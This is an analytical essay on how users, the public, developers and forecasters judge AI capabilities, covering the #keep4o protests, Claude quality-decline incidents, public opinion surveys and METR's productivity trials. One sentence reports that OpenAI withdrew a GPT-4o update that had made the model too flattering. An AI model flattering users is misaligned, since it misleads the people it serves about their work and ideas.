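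People also seemed to use AI for a wider range of topics. Karnam and colleagues measured the variety of each person's topics with the Shannon index, which is 0 for someone who sticks to one topic and ln *n* for someone who divides conversations equally among *n* topics. The index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, equivalent to an increase from about 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. Copilot users, in contrast, had narrowed their range.

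The difference may come partly from who took part. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT briefly and gave up. The index also tends to rise when people talk to the chatbot more. The maximum score is 1.1 for someone who holds three conversations in a period and 1.8 for someone who holds six.

Even in a study of 300 people, averages can shift because new users arrive as well as because individuals change. The participants' histories covered an average of 714 days, but the analysis ran for almost three years, so many of them must have joined partway through. The 2025 averages include people who were not in the 2023 averages. Following each person from a few months before a model release to a few months after it would avoid this problem.

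Users' beliefs about a model are hard to infer from the topics they discuss with it. Programming made up a 52% smaller share of conversations with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, but this is weak evidence that people thought the newer model was worse at programming. If they held twice as many conversations in total, they would have asked almost as many programming questions as before, and some programmers may have moved to other tools.

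The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT as human-like stayed between 20% and 30%, while the share of ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself as human-like, for example by saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to 60%. This is only weak evidence that people's view of ChatGPT stayed the same, because most of the user messages that Karnam and colleagues counted only addressed it as "you", which people can do out of habit, whatever they think it is.

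## Case reports of releases that users resisted, misread or missed

Chat logs record what people did after a release but seldom what they thought of it. Public complaints are evidence of what people thought, but only of those who complained. For a few releases, there were enough complaints and later explanations to compare what users believed with what had changed.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

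GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users could no longer select the old model. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025), they had no warning, and many complained that GPT-5 lacked personality. The next day, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

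Some users formed their first impressions of GPT-5 while part of ChatGPT was broken. An "autoswitcher" was supposed to choose how GPT-5 handled each question, but Altman admitted that it was down for much of launch day (9to5Mac, 2025). The outage may have made the model seem less capable, and users who got a poor answer to a hard question that day could easily have blamed GPT-5 itself.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August with the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted to protest GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." That user could have judged GPT-5's capability accurately and still wanted GPT-4o back.

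Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts, which a language model then sorted by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said there was no equivalent alternative. Another 29% appealed to users' rights. (A post could count towards two reasons.)

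Lai found that 52% of the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The sample is tiny, and people who complain of being forced are likely to talk about rights anyway. But if users mainly wanted a choice, a better GPT-5 would not have satisfied them.

Neither study can show how many users preferred GPT-4o, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to post under #keep4o. The posts also came from few accounts, 381 in Lai's sample and 6,270 in Wu's.

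In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about nine companies' models. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because the earlier complaints died down.

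Such figures are an unreliable measure of what people think a model can do. The largest negative shift followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, when posts jumped from 119 to 2,253 and many newcomers complained that they couldn't get the service to work. Posts comparing R1 with other models were much more favourable. The most positive shift followed Claude 4, which arrived just as Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available, so people may have been praising the tool. GPT-4o itself disappointed many people at its launch in May 2024 because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features they could not yet use.

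### Whether users had misjudged GPT-5

Many protesters said newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations, including ones about grief, loneliness and self-harm. Keeman and Keeman ran each conversation five times on each model and had a language model score every reply from 1 to 10.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
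|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had misdiagnosed the change. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered its best moments. A third model they tested, o4-mini, varied even more in empathy, but users did not come to love it. They think this is because few people used it for conversation.

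The test doesn't show that the protesters were wrong. Two replies can both score 9 for empathy and still feel different, and no human judges checked the scores. Keeman and Keeman also used the smaller GPT-5-mini outside ChatGPT, while the August complaints were about GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The first author's company owns the scoring software.

In a scenario where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. This was one scenario with five runs, but it shows how someone who defended GPT-4o could feel well supported by it and not know about a serious failure. A person in distress is poorly placed to check whether the chatbot has recognised the danger.

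Complaints about how well a model does work tasks are easier to treat as beliefs about its capabilities, and some were probably accurate. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an early study of Japanese and English comments, quotes one English speaker who said the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Another said it was sometimes better than the old model but worse than competitors on other tasks. Xu and Wu's tests of later OpenAI models also found both losses and gains.

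To tell whether users misjudged a new model or just preferred the old one, researchers could send users' own requests to both models, hide which model wrote each answer, and ask users to mark errors and choose their preferred answer as separate steps.

Even people who kept using GPT-4o did not always get the same system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Wu classed 7.9% of the posts as mainly about this kind of intervention.

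OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about its earlier removal had led it to give newer models more adjustable warmth and style. Fortune (2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people. The share was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Others may have preferred GPT-4o but not enough to keep changing the default.

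### Complaints that a model has got worse

Users have also suspected declines that no developer had announced. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the most striking result: GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June.

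Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the test contained only primes. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", but neither could tell primes from composites. If the March version said "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, regardless of the number they were given, both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

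Their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but people needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Anyone who kept using an old prompt, as many people seem to do in the chat logs, could therefore get worse answers from an equally capable model.

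The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and thought people were more likely noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. He considered OpenAI's lack of release notes a bigger problem. In April 2024, people also complained that Claude 3 had gotten worse. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who replied that the model's files, software and settings were the same as at launch. If so, those users had perceived a decline that had not happened.

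In August 2025, Claude users were right. As developers shared examples of worse code, some speculated that Anthropic was limiting quality to save capacity or had secretly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic then found three faults in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
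- From 25 August, another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- At about the same time, a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on particular chips, sometimes made Claude overlook the most probable next word.

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand. If that is true, users had correctly noticed a decline but guessed the wrong cause. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the faults.

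Users' reports conflicted because their experiences differed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. One programmer could therefore get a run of poor responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

The episode also weakens the reassurance given in 2024, because a model's answers can change even when its files stay the same, and a company's tests can miss a real fault.

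Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the models. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. In one later test, that instruction lowered performance by 3%. Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves did not cause the problem. Programmers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected.

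Users could have reversed the first change by selecting a higher setting. Anthropic had explained the new default in the product and later added more notices, but most users kept the default. Some may have been content with faster answers, while others may have ignored the notices or not connected the setting with the quality of their code. The capability was still available at the higher setting, but users who kept the default were right to expect less from the product.

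These cases show that complaints can reveal faults that a developer's tests miss, but they don't show how reliably users notice a decline. There are always some complaints, and Anthropic said it had trouble distinguishing the first reports in 2026 from normal variation. Anthropic could test this better by checking whether users whose requests went to the wrong servers in 2025 complained more often than similar users whose requests didn't, although its privacy rules limit access to such records.

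### People who judge AI by an old or free model

Users who have stopped paying attention won't complain about a release. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes an argument made in April 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that two groups were talking past each other about AI. One group had tried a free version of ChatGPT, perhaps the year before, or its voice mode, and remembered silly mistakes. The other used the newest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research.

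Karpathy attributed the gap partly to how developers train models. A computer can run a program, check whether it passes a test, and reward the model if it does. Advice and essays are much harder to score automatically, so progress there has been slower. Companies also earn more from programming tools. Even someone who pays for the best model may therefore see little improvement if they use it only for everyday questions.

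The interface people use can also mislead them about a model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, ChatGPT's voice mode answered April 2024, which led Willison (2026) to identify it as a model from the GPT-4o era. He pointed out that many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. Someone who tried voice mode when he wrote could have judged it accurately and still been badly wrong about ChatGPT's written answers.

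Before GPT-5, few people used OpenAI's stronger reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Users had to select them from a menu. On 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's Altman said that daily use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025).

These figures don't show how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. If every Plus subscriber had used one on one day in 14, only about 7% would have used one on any given day. The rise also doesn't show that people had learned to choose better models, because ChatGPT had begun choosing for them. The release angered GPT-4o's admirers, but it probably gave many other people their first experience of a reasoning model, whether or not they knew it.

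Access tiers now matter less for some everyday questions. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.6 Luna, with a button for harder questions, while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports tests of both models on financial, medical and legal questions. Luna gave about 38 answers with a factual error, and Sol about 32, for every 100 from the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. On this internal test, someone who had not tried ChatGPT since the earlier model would have missed a much larger improvement in accuracy than someone using the free model. But the test didn't cover long programming tasks, where Karpathy saw the largest gap, and OpenAI used a different version of Sol in its programming tool.

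Karpathy's explanation also suggests that enthusiasts who mainly use AI to program may expect too much of it elsewhere, if progress has been fastest in programming. The experiments on projection make this plausible, since people infer a lot from success at something they find hard. A programmer who watches an AI reorganise a large program may assume it also gives excellent advice about a family dispute, where a mistake is much harder to spot.

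Both groups could be wrong at once. In this hypothetical case, a lapsed user still expects what the old free model could do, and a programmer expects the current model to do everything as well as it programs:

| | Programming tasks | Everyday advice |
|---|---|---|
| Old free model's success rate | 40% | 65% |
| Current best model's success rate | 85% | 70% |
| Lapsed user's prediction for the current model | 40% | 65% |
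| Programmer's prediction for the current model | 85% | 85% |

The programmer's beliefs are more accurate on average, but the lapsed user's are more accurate about everyday advice. A survey with questions only about "AI" in general could fail to reveal either error, and one with questions only about advice would make the lapsed user look better informed.

To test the two claims, researchers would need to record which model each person had used, when, and for what. They could then ask each person to predict how well a named model would do on both kinds of task, and compare the predictions with its actual results. Karpathy's claim implies that lapsed users' predictions would match the older model they remember. The counter-argument implies that programmers would overestimate how good the model's advice is more than other users of the same model.

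People who pay for AI may already think more highly of it, so researchers should also give a randomly chosen group of lapsed users free access to the current model. If those users try it on both programming and advice tasks and can check the results, their predictions should rise much more for programming.

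## Surveys of what the public believes AI can do

Chat logs and complaints come only from people who use AI, while surveys also reach people who have never tried a chatbot or who tried one and gave up. But reports on public opinion of AI often mix answers about how it works, what it can do now and how people feel about it. Someone might wrongly think that a chatbot copies its answers from a database, correctly think that it translates well, and still dislike it. Only answers about what AI can do now express capability beliefs, which researchers could check against its performance.

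### How people think AI works

In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up answers in a database. A language model composes each answer using patterns it learned in training, but many chatbots can also search the web, so these respondents were partly right about some requests.

Students may not know much more about AI than the general public. For *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026) collected concept maps, or diagrams of linked ideas, from 64 students on a technology ethics course. The maps mostly showed declarative knowledge, such as the names and uses of tools. They showed little procedural knowledge of how AI works or conditional knowledge of when and why to use it.

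Conditional knowledge is the closest of these to knowing the error boundary. A student who can name six chatbots but can't say which tasks not to give them would do badly on the boundary test. However, a map shows only what a student thought to draw, and the researchers did not ask students to predict how an AI would perform.

CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India (CNTI, 2026). The users generally trusted chatbots, though few knew much about how they work.

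A wrong idea of how AI works could lead to wrong predictions about its behavior. If a chatbot copied its answers from a database, it should answer the same question the same way every time, indicate when it had no entry, and be unable to write a poem about the user's dog. Someone who believed this would trust an invented legal case too readily and doubt that the chatbot could write the poem. They might also expect a new version to know more facts but not to reason any better.

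But many people know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the technical explanation. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. It found that 74.4% agreed that an AI's definitive answer might still be wrong, but only 39.7% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating". So at least 34.7% knew about the problem without claiming to understand the word for it. Some had probably learned from experience, since 53.3% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

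A correct idea of how AI works can mislead people too. Someone who knows that a language model predicts the next word may conclude that it can only repeat familiar phrases and could never solve a new mathematics problem. To find out how much these ideas affect people's expectations, researchers would need to ask the same people how a chatbot works and which of a set of tasks it will get right. They could then check whether people who understand the mechanism make better predictions than people who misunderstand it but have used chatbots just as much.

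### What people think AI can do now

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,122 US citizens how AI compares with people who do various tasks professionally, and how it will compare in ten years. In this table, "as good" combines the answers "about equal", "somewhat better" and "much better".

| Task | As good now | Worse now | Not sure | As good in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 65% | 22% | 12% | 76% |
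| Creating software | 53% | 27% | 20% | 64% |
| Creating visual art | 44% | 42% | 14% | 52% |
| Conducting scientific research | 44% | 39% | 17% | 56% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 41% | 43% | 17% | 55% |
| Writing news articles | 38% | 46% | 14% | 51% |
| Providing customer service | 37% | 50% | 12% | 46% |
| Writing TV scripts | 33% | 48% | 18% | 45% |
| Driving cars | 31% | 54% | 14% | 46% |
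| Conducting therapy | 25% | 58% | 17% | 35% |

Many people evidently judge AI task by task. At least 40% of respondents must have thought AI was as good as professionals at translation but not at therapy, because the rows for those two tasks differ by 40 percentage points.

It is much harder to tell whether these beliefs were accurate. "Creating software" could mean making a web page or an operating system, and "driving cars" could mean a driverless taxi or a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. YouGov also didn't specify which AI it meant, so one person may have had a free chatbot in mind and another the best model available, like the two groups in Karpathy's argument.

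YouGov interviewed people from 8 to 11 August 2025, starting the day after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so most answers must have reflected earlier models. Many can hardly have reflected recent experience, since 30% of people said they never used AI tools and another 21% used them less than once a month. If YouGov had asked the same people the same question in July and November, it could have measured whether the release changed their minds.

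The share of respondents who thought AI would be as good as professionals in ten years was only 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the task, than the share who thought it already was. This doesn't prove that people expected AI to stop improving, since someone can expect a lot of progress without expecting AI to reach a professional's level. But people who do expect little change have little reason to try a chatbot again, so their old beliefs could persist.

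Anthropic asked a similar question in a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. In November and December 2025, 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over rated how well AI could "perform this task today" for 14 work tasks. The share who thought AI was at least as good as people ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research (Anthropic, 2026).

YouGov's figures from a few months earlier were 44% for scientific research and 37% for customer service. Differences in wording probably explain most of the gap between the two surveys, since both samples came from YouGov's online panel. Research at work can mean looking up a supplier, while scientific research by professionals is a much higher standard. The gap therefore doesn't show that 31% of the public had changed their minds about research by the end of the year.

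Summaries can also make beliefs look stronger than they were. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes the survey of Claude users in Anthropic's June report. About 33% of them thought AI could do 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and about 4% said their whole job. In total, 51% said 30% or more. The headline would be right only if everyone in the 30 to 60% group had meant at least half. If that group's answers were spread evenly across the range, about 29% of all users would have said half or more.

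### Checking these beliefs against tests

Very few of these beliefs can be compared with a test from around the same time. These are some of the closest matches:

| Belief | Date | Share who held it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may get a fact wrong | October 2025 | 65.6% | Eight AI search tools got over 60% of queries wrong in March 2025 |
| AI with internet access never makes things up | October 2025 | 8.6% | The same test |
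| AI is at least as good as people at research | November–December 2025 | 75% | The same test, but it has no scores for people |
| AI is at least as good as professionals at therapy | August 2025 | 25% | GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 out of 10 in one scripted conversation, but no therapists took the test |

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested the search tools. TechRadar's *I've got bad news if you use ChatGPT or any other AI* quotes the center's complaints about "confident presentations of incorrect information" and misleading attributions. The therapy result comes from Keeman and Keeman's study, described earlier.

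Only the first two beliefs can be marked right or wrong, and most people got them right. On internet access, 67.6% rejected the false claim, 23.7% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 8.6% accepted it. Fewer people (50.9%) rejected the subtler claim that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 18.0% accepted it. People who believe this may blame themselves when a chatbot makes something up, and trust it too much when they think they have written a good prompt.

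The other two beliefs are about whether AI matches people, so a test would have to compare AI with people. An AI that gets 60% of queries wrong could still beat a person who gets 70% wrong. The Tow Center's result shows that AI search was unreliable on those queries, but the 75% may have been thinking of quite different research.

Knowing that AI can make mistakes is also a poor test of whether people are keeping up, because every chatbot in these surveys could make mistakes, as could earlier ones. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023, caught it inventing a fact and never used it again could answer all of Eom and colleagues' questions about errors correctly. To detect lag, researchers need statements that used to be true but no longer are, such as the claim that the best models fail a particular test they have since passed.

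People can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing where it makes them. In the same survey, 48.8% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, and at least 14.4% must have believed both this and that it may get a fact wrong. Someone could hold both beliefs whether they expect one error in five answers or one in 500, and only a question about a specific task could show which they expect.

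### Why nobody knows how far the public lags behind

Researchers have hardly measured how far the general public's beliefs about AI lag behind its capabilities. Doing so would require asking the same capability question on two or more dates and recording what AI could do on each. Repeated surveys have mostly tracked other things. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), nearly half of Americans reported hearing a good deal about AI, compared with a little more than a third the year before. Hearing more about AI could make people better informed, or only more familiar with the advertising. Anthropic's Public Record may eventually fill the gap, since Anthropic plans to repeat it and calls the 2025 results a baseline.

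Repeating a question would not be quite enough, however. Suppose that AI first matches professional translators on an agreed test in January 2025. In this hypothetical case, surveys a year apart ask whether it can:

| Date | Share who say AI matches professionals |
|---|---|
| Just before January 2025 | 30% |
| January 2026 | 45% |
| January 2027 | 55% |

More than half the public is right by the middle of 2026, which looks like a lag of about 18 months. But 30% had said yes before it was true, so they were overestimating AI at the time. If none of them changed their answer, only about 36% of everyone else (25 of 70 percentage points) had changed their minds after two years. Researchers could distinguish people who changed their minds from those who had said yes all along by surveying the same people each time.

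They would also need large samples. YouGov puts the margin of error for its survey at 3.9 points, so the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 5.5 points. Opinion could drift by several points a year without the surveys detecting it. With samples as large as Anthropic's, the margin for a change in national opinion would be less than 1 point.

### What people expect by 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of expectations about AI, compares US adults with employees of Anthropic, the AI developer that published the study. Both groups answered mostly the same questions.

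| By 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI will be able to cover | 28% (workers) | 75% |

The average shares of working time come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll the same month. Between 12 and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, so the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery were about 31 to 34% of everyone asked. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, which may have led some who were undecided to give an opinion.

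The gap between staff and the public in the table doesn't measure how far the public has fallen behind, because it would be the same size whether the staff were right, the public were right, or the truth lay somewhere between them. Staff may be better informed, because they use the newest models every day and may know about ones the company hasn't released. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, and their colleagues probably reinforce that expectation.

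Both groups could be right on the questions about work. A nurse who expects AI to be able to do a fifth of her work and a programmer who expects it to do four-fifths of his are making predictions about different jobs. Researchers could remove much of this difference by comparing Anthropic's staff with people who have the same jobs at companies that don't develop AI.

The Nobel question is about the same event for everyone, so it will eventually have an answer if people can agree on which discoveries count. But one outcome won't show which group was better calibrated. If AI makes such a discovery, someone who thought it 55% likely and someone who was certain will both have been right to say yes. Researchers who score forecasts therefore prefer to ask many questions and collect a probability for each.

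Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, and customers and investors have more reason to pay for it if they expect rapid progress. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the name "expectations gap", which can suggest that the public needs to catch up. Sacher and colleagues also ran the answers through Anthropic's own economic model. The public's median answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the staff's implied growth of 17.1%. Nobody in either survey forecast these growth rates, and a different model would produce different ones from the same answers.

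The most interesting result on the question of lag is that the public and the staff had similar views of what AI could already do, according to 박정환, though they differed about the future. The researchers listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to Nobel-level discoveries, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional.

This is some evidence that the public is not far behind. If employees of an AI company are well informed about current models, then the people who agreed with them were, on average, well informed too. But both groups could be making the same mistake, and asking about broad tasks can hide large differences in what people believe. A person who has seen a chatbot write one decent email and an engineer who lets one answer customers unsupervised might both say that AI can already write emails. The public's average could also be right because underestimates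 and overestimates cancel out.

The two groups' answers about time saved suggest that their experiences differ. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. Sacher and colleagues think expectations differ more because of this kind of experience than because of different theories about the labour market. The staff may have better tools, more practice or work that suits AI better, and the survey can't separate these. People also sometimes misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

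Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults five weeks later. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, while the growth rate implied by the median answers hardly changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. If about half of each sample answered the Nobel question, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points. But this answer moved the most, so chance probably exaggerated the change. The question was also about 2030, so people may have revised their view of how fast AI is improving without changing their view of what it can do now.

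Predictions about the near future would be easier to check. Far more Claude users estimated that AI could do at least 60% of their work in 12 months than said it could do that much now. Anthropic found that the people who already delegated the most work to AI expected it to take on more of their tasks in the next year, and were also the most optimistic about how this would affect their pay and job security. In mid-2027, Anthropic could ask the same people what AI can do and compare their answers with their predictions. That would test their expectations against their later beliefs, though not against AI's actual performance.

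### Rising use and low approval

People can use AI more without coming to like it. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports a survey in which 49% of Americans used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Search Engine Journal describes a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in which people were using AI tools but expected AI to hurt society, make personal data less secure or move too fast.

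Other pollsters found similar results. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and that 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that more than 7,300 adults gave AI an average of 42 out of 100 on an index of public feeling in October 2026. The figures of 49% and 65% for use in the same year show how much results depend on the wording and the sample, so comparing one pollster's earlier figure with another's later one could produce a misleading trend.

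None of this measures how accurate people's beliefs about AI are. People may dislike AI because they think it works badly or because they think it works well enough to take their jobs. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But in the Anthropic Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Heavy users may have seen more of AI's limitations, or they may have jobs that feel safer. A fall in approval after a new release could therefore mean that people had lowered their opinion of AI's abilities or that they had come to see how much it could do.

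## Developers' and forecasters' beliefs scored against outcomes

Most survey answers about AI can't be marked right or wrong, but a few beliefs can, because someone recorded them and later measured what happened. These beliefs come mainly from programmers, AI researchers and practised forecasters, who know AI much better than the average chatbot user does. If knowing AI well were enough to make people's beliefs about it accurate, theirs should be.

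### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The trial had four steps:

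1. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers decided at random, as if by tossing a coin, whether to allow AI on each task.
3. The programmers did the work, usually had a colleague review it, and reported how long it had taken. Most also recorded their screens.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their times.

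When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | What a one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Prediction by 34 economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
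| Prediction by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The machine-learning experts' forecasts were no closer to the measured result than the economists', though the machine-learning experts presumably knew the most about AI. Both groups had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for an accurate answer. The programmers' estimate moved only 4 percentage points towards the measured result after months of work with the tools.

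The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their predicted times correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they overestimated what AI added. Outdated beliefs about AI don't explain this error, since someone who remembered a weaker tool would have expected too little from the new one.

Practice may not have helped partly because a programmer does each task only once, with AI or without, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Participants also did only about 15 tasks each. If similar tasks often differ in length by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons unrelated to AI, a programmer would need about 130 tasks with AI and 130 without to detect a 19% slowdown by the standard of proof used in the theory section.

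Random errors in the programmers' guesses would have roughly cancelled out, so something must have pushed most of the guesses in the same direction. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on effort unclear. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen.

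### Objections to the trial

The study had only 16 participants, so the result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. Participants also knew when they were using AI and reported their own times, although other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results.

The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The work itself is a better explanation for the slowdown than inexperience. The projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Programmers also slowed down more on tasks they knew better, where they needed help least. Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible causes and found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn against concluding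 that AI slows down most programmers.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that such studies lag far behind the tools. That is a good reason not to use the 19% figure as a guide to current models. But the objection doesn't affect the 39-percentage-point gap between what these people believed and what happened, because the belief and the outcome both concern the same tools.

### METR's later measurements

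METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that those ten took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

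METR considers these figures an unreliable measure of the effect's size, and probably too pessimistic. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

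Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts three of them to 15 minutes and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 10 hours to 7.75, a saving of 22.5%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to account for the missing people and tasks and estimates a speedup of about 20%. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, so this isn't a best guess. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, concludes that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible because enthusiasts won't work without AI. METR is less pessimistic and suggests shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

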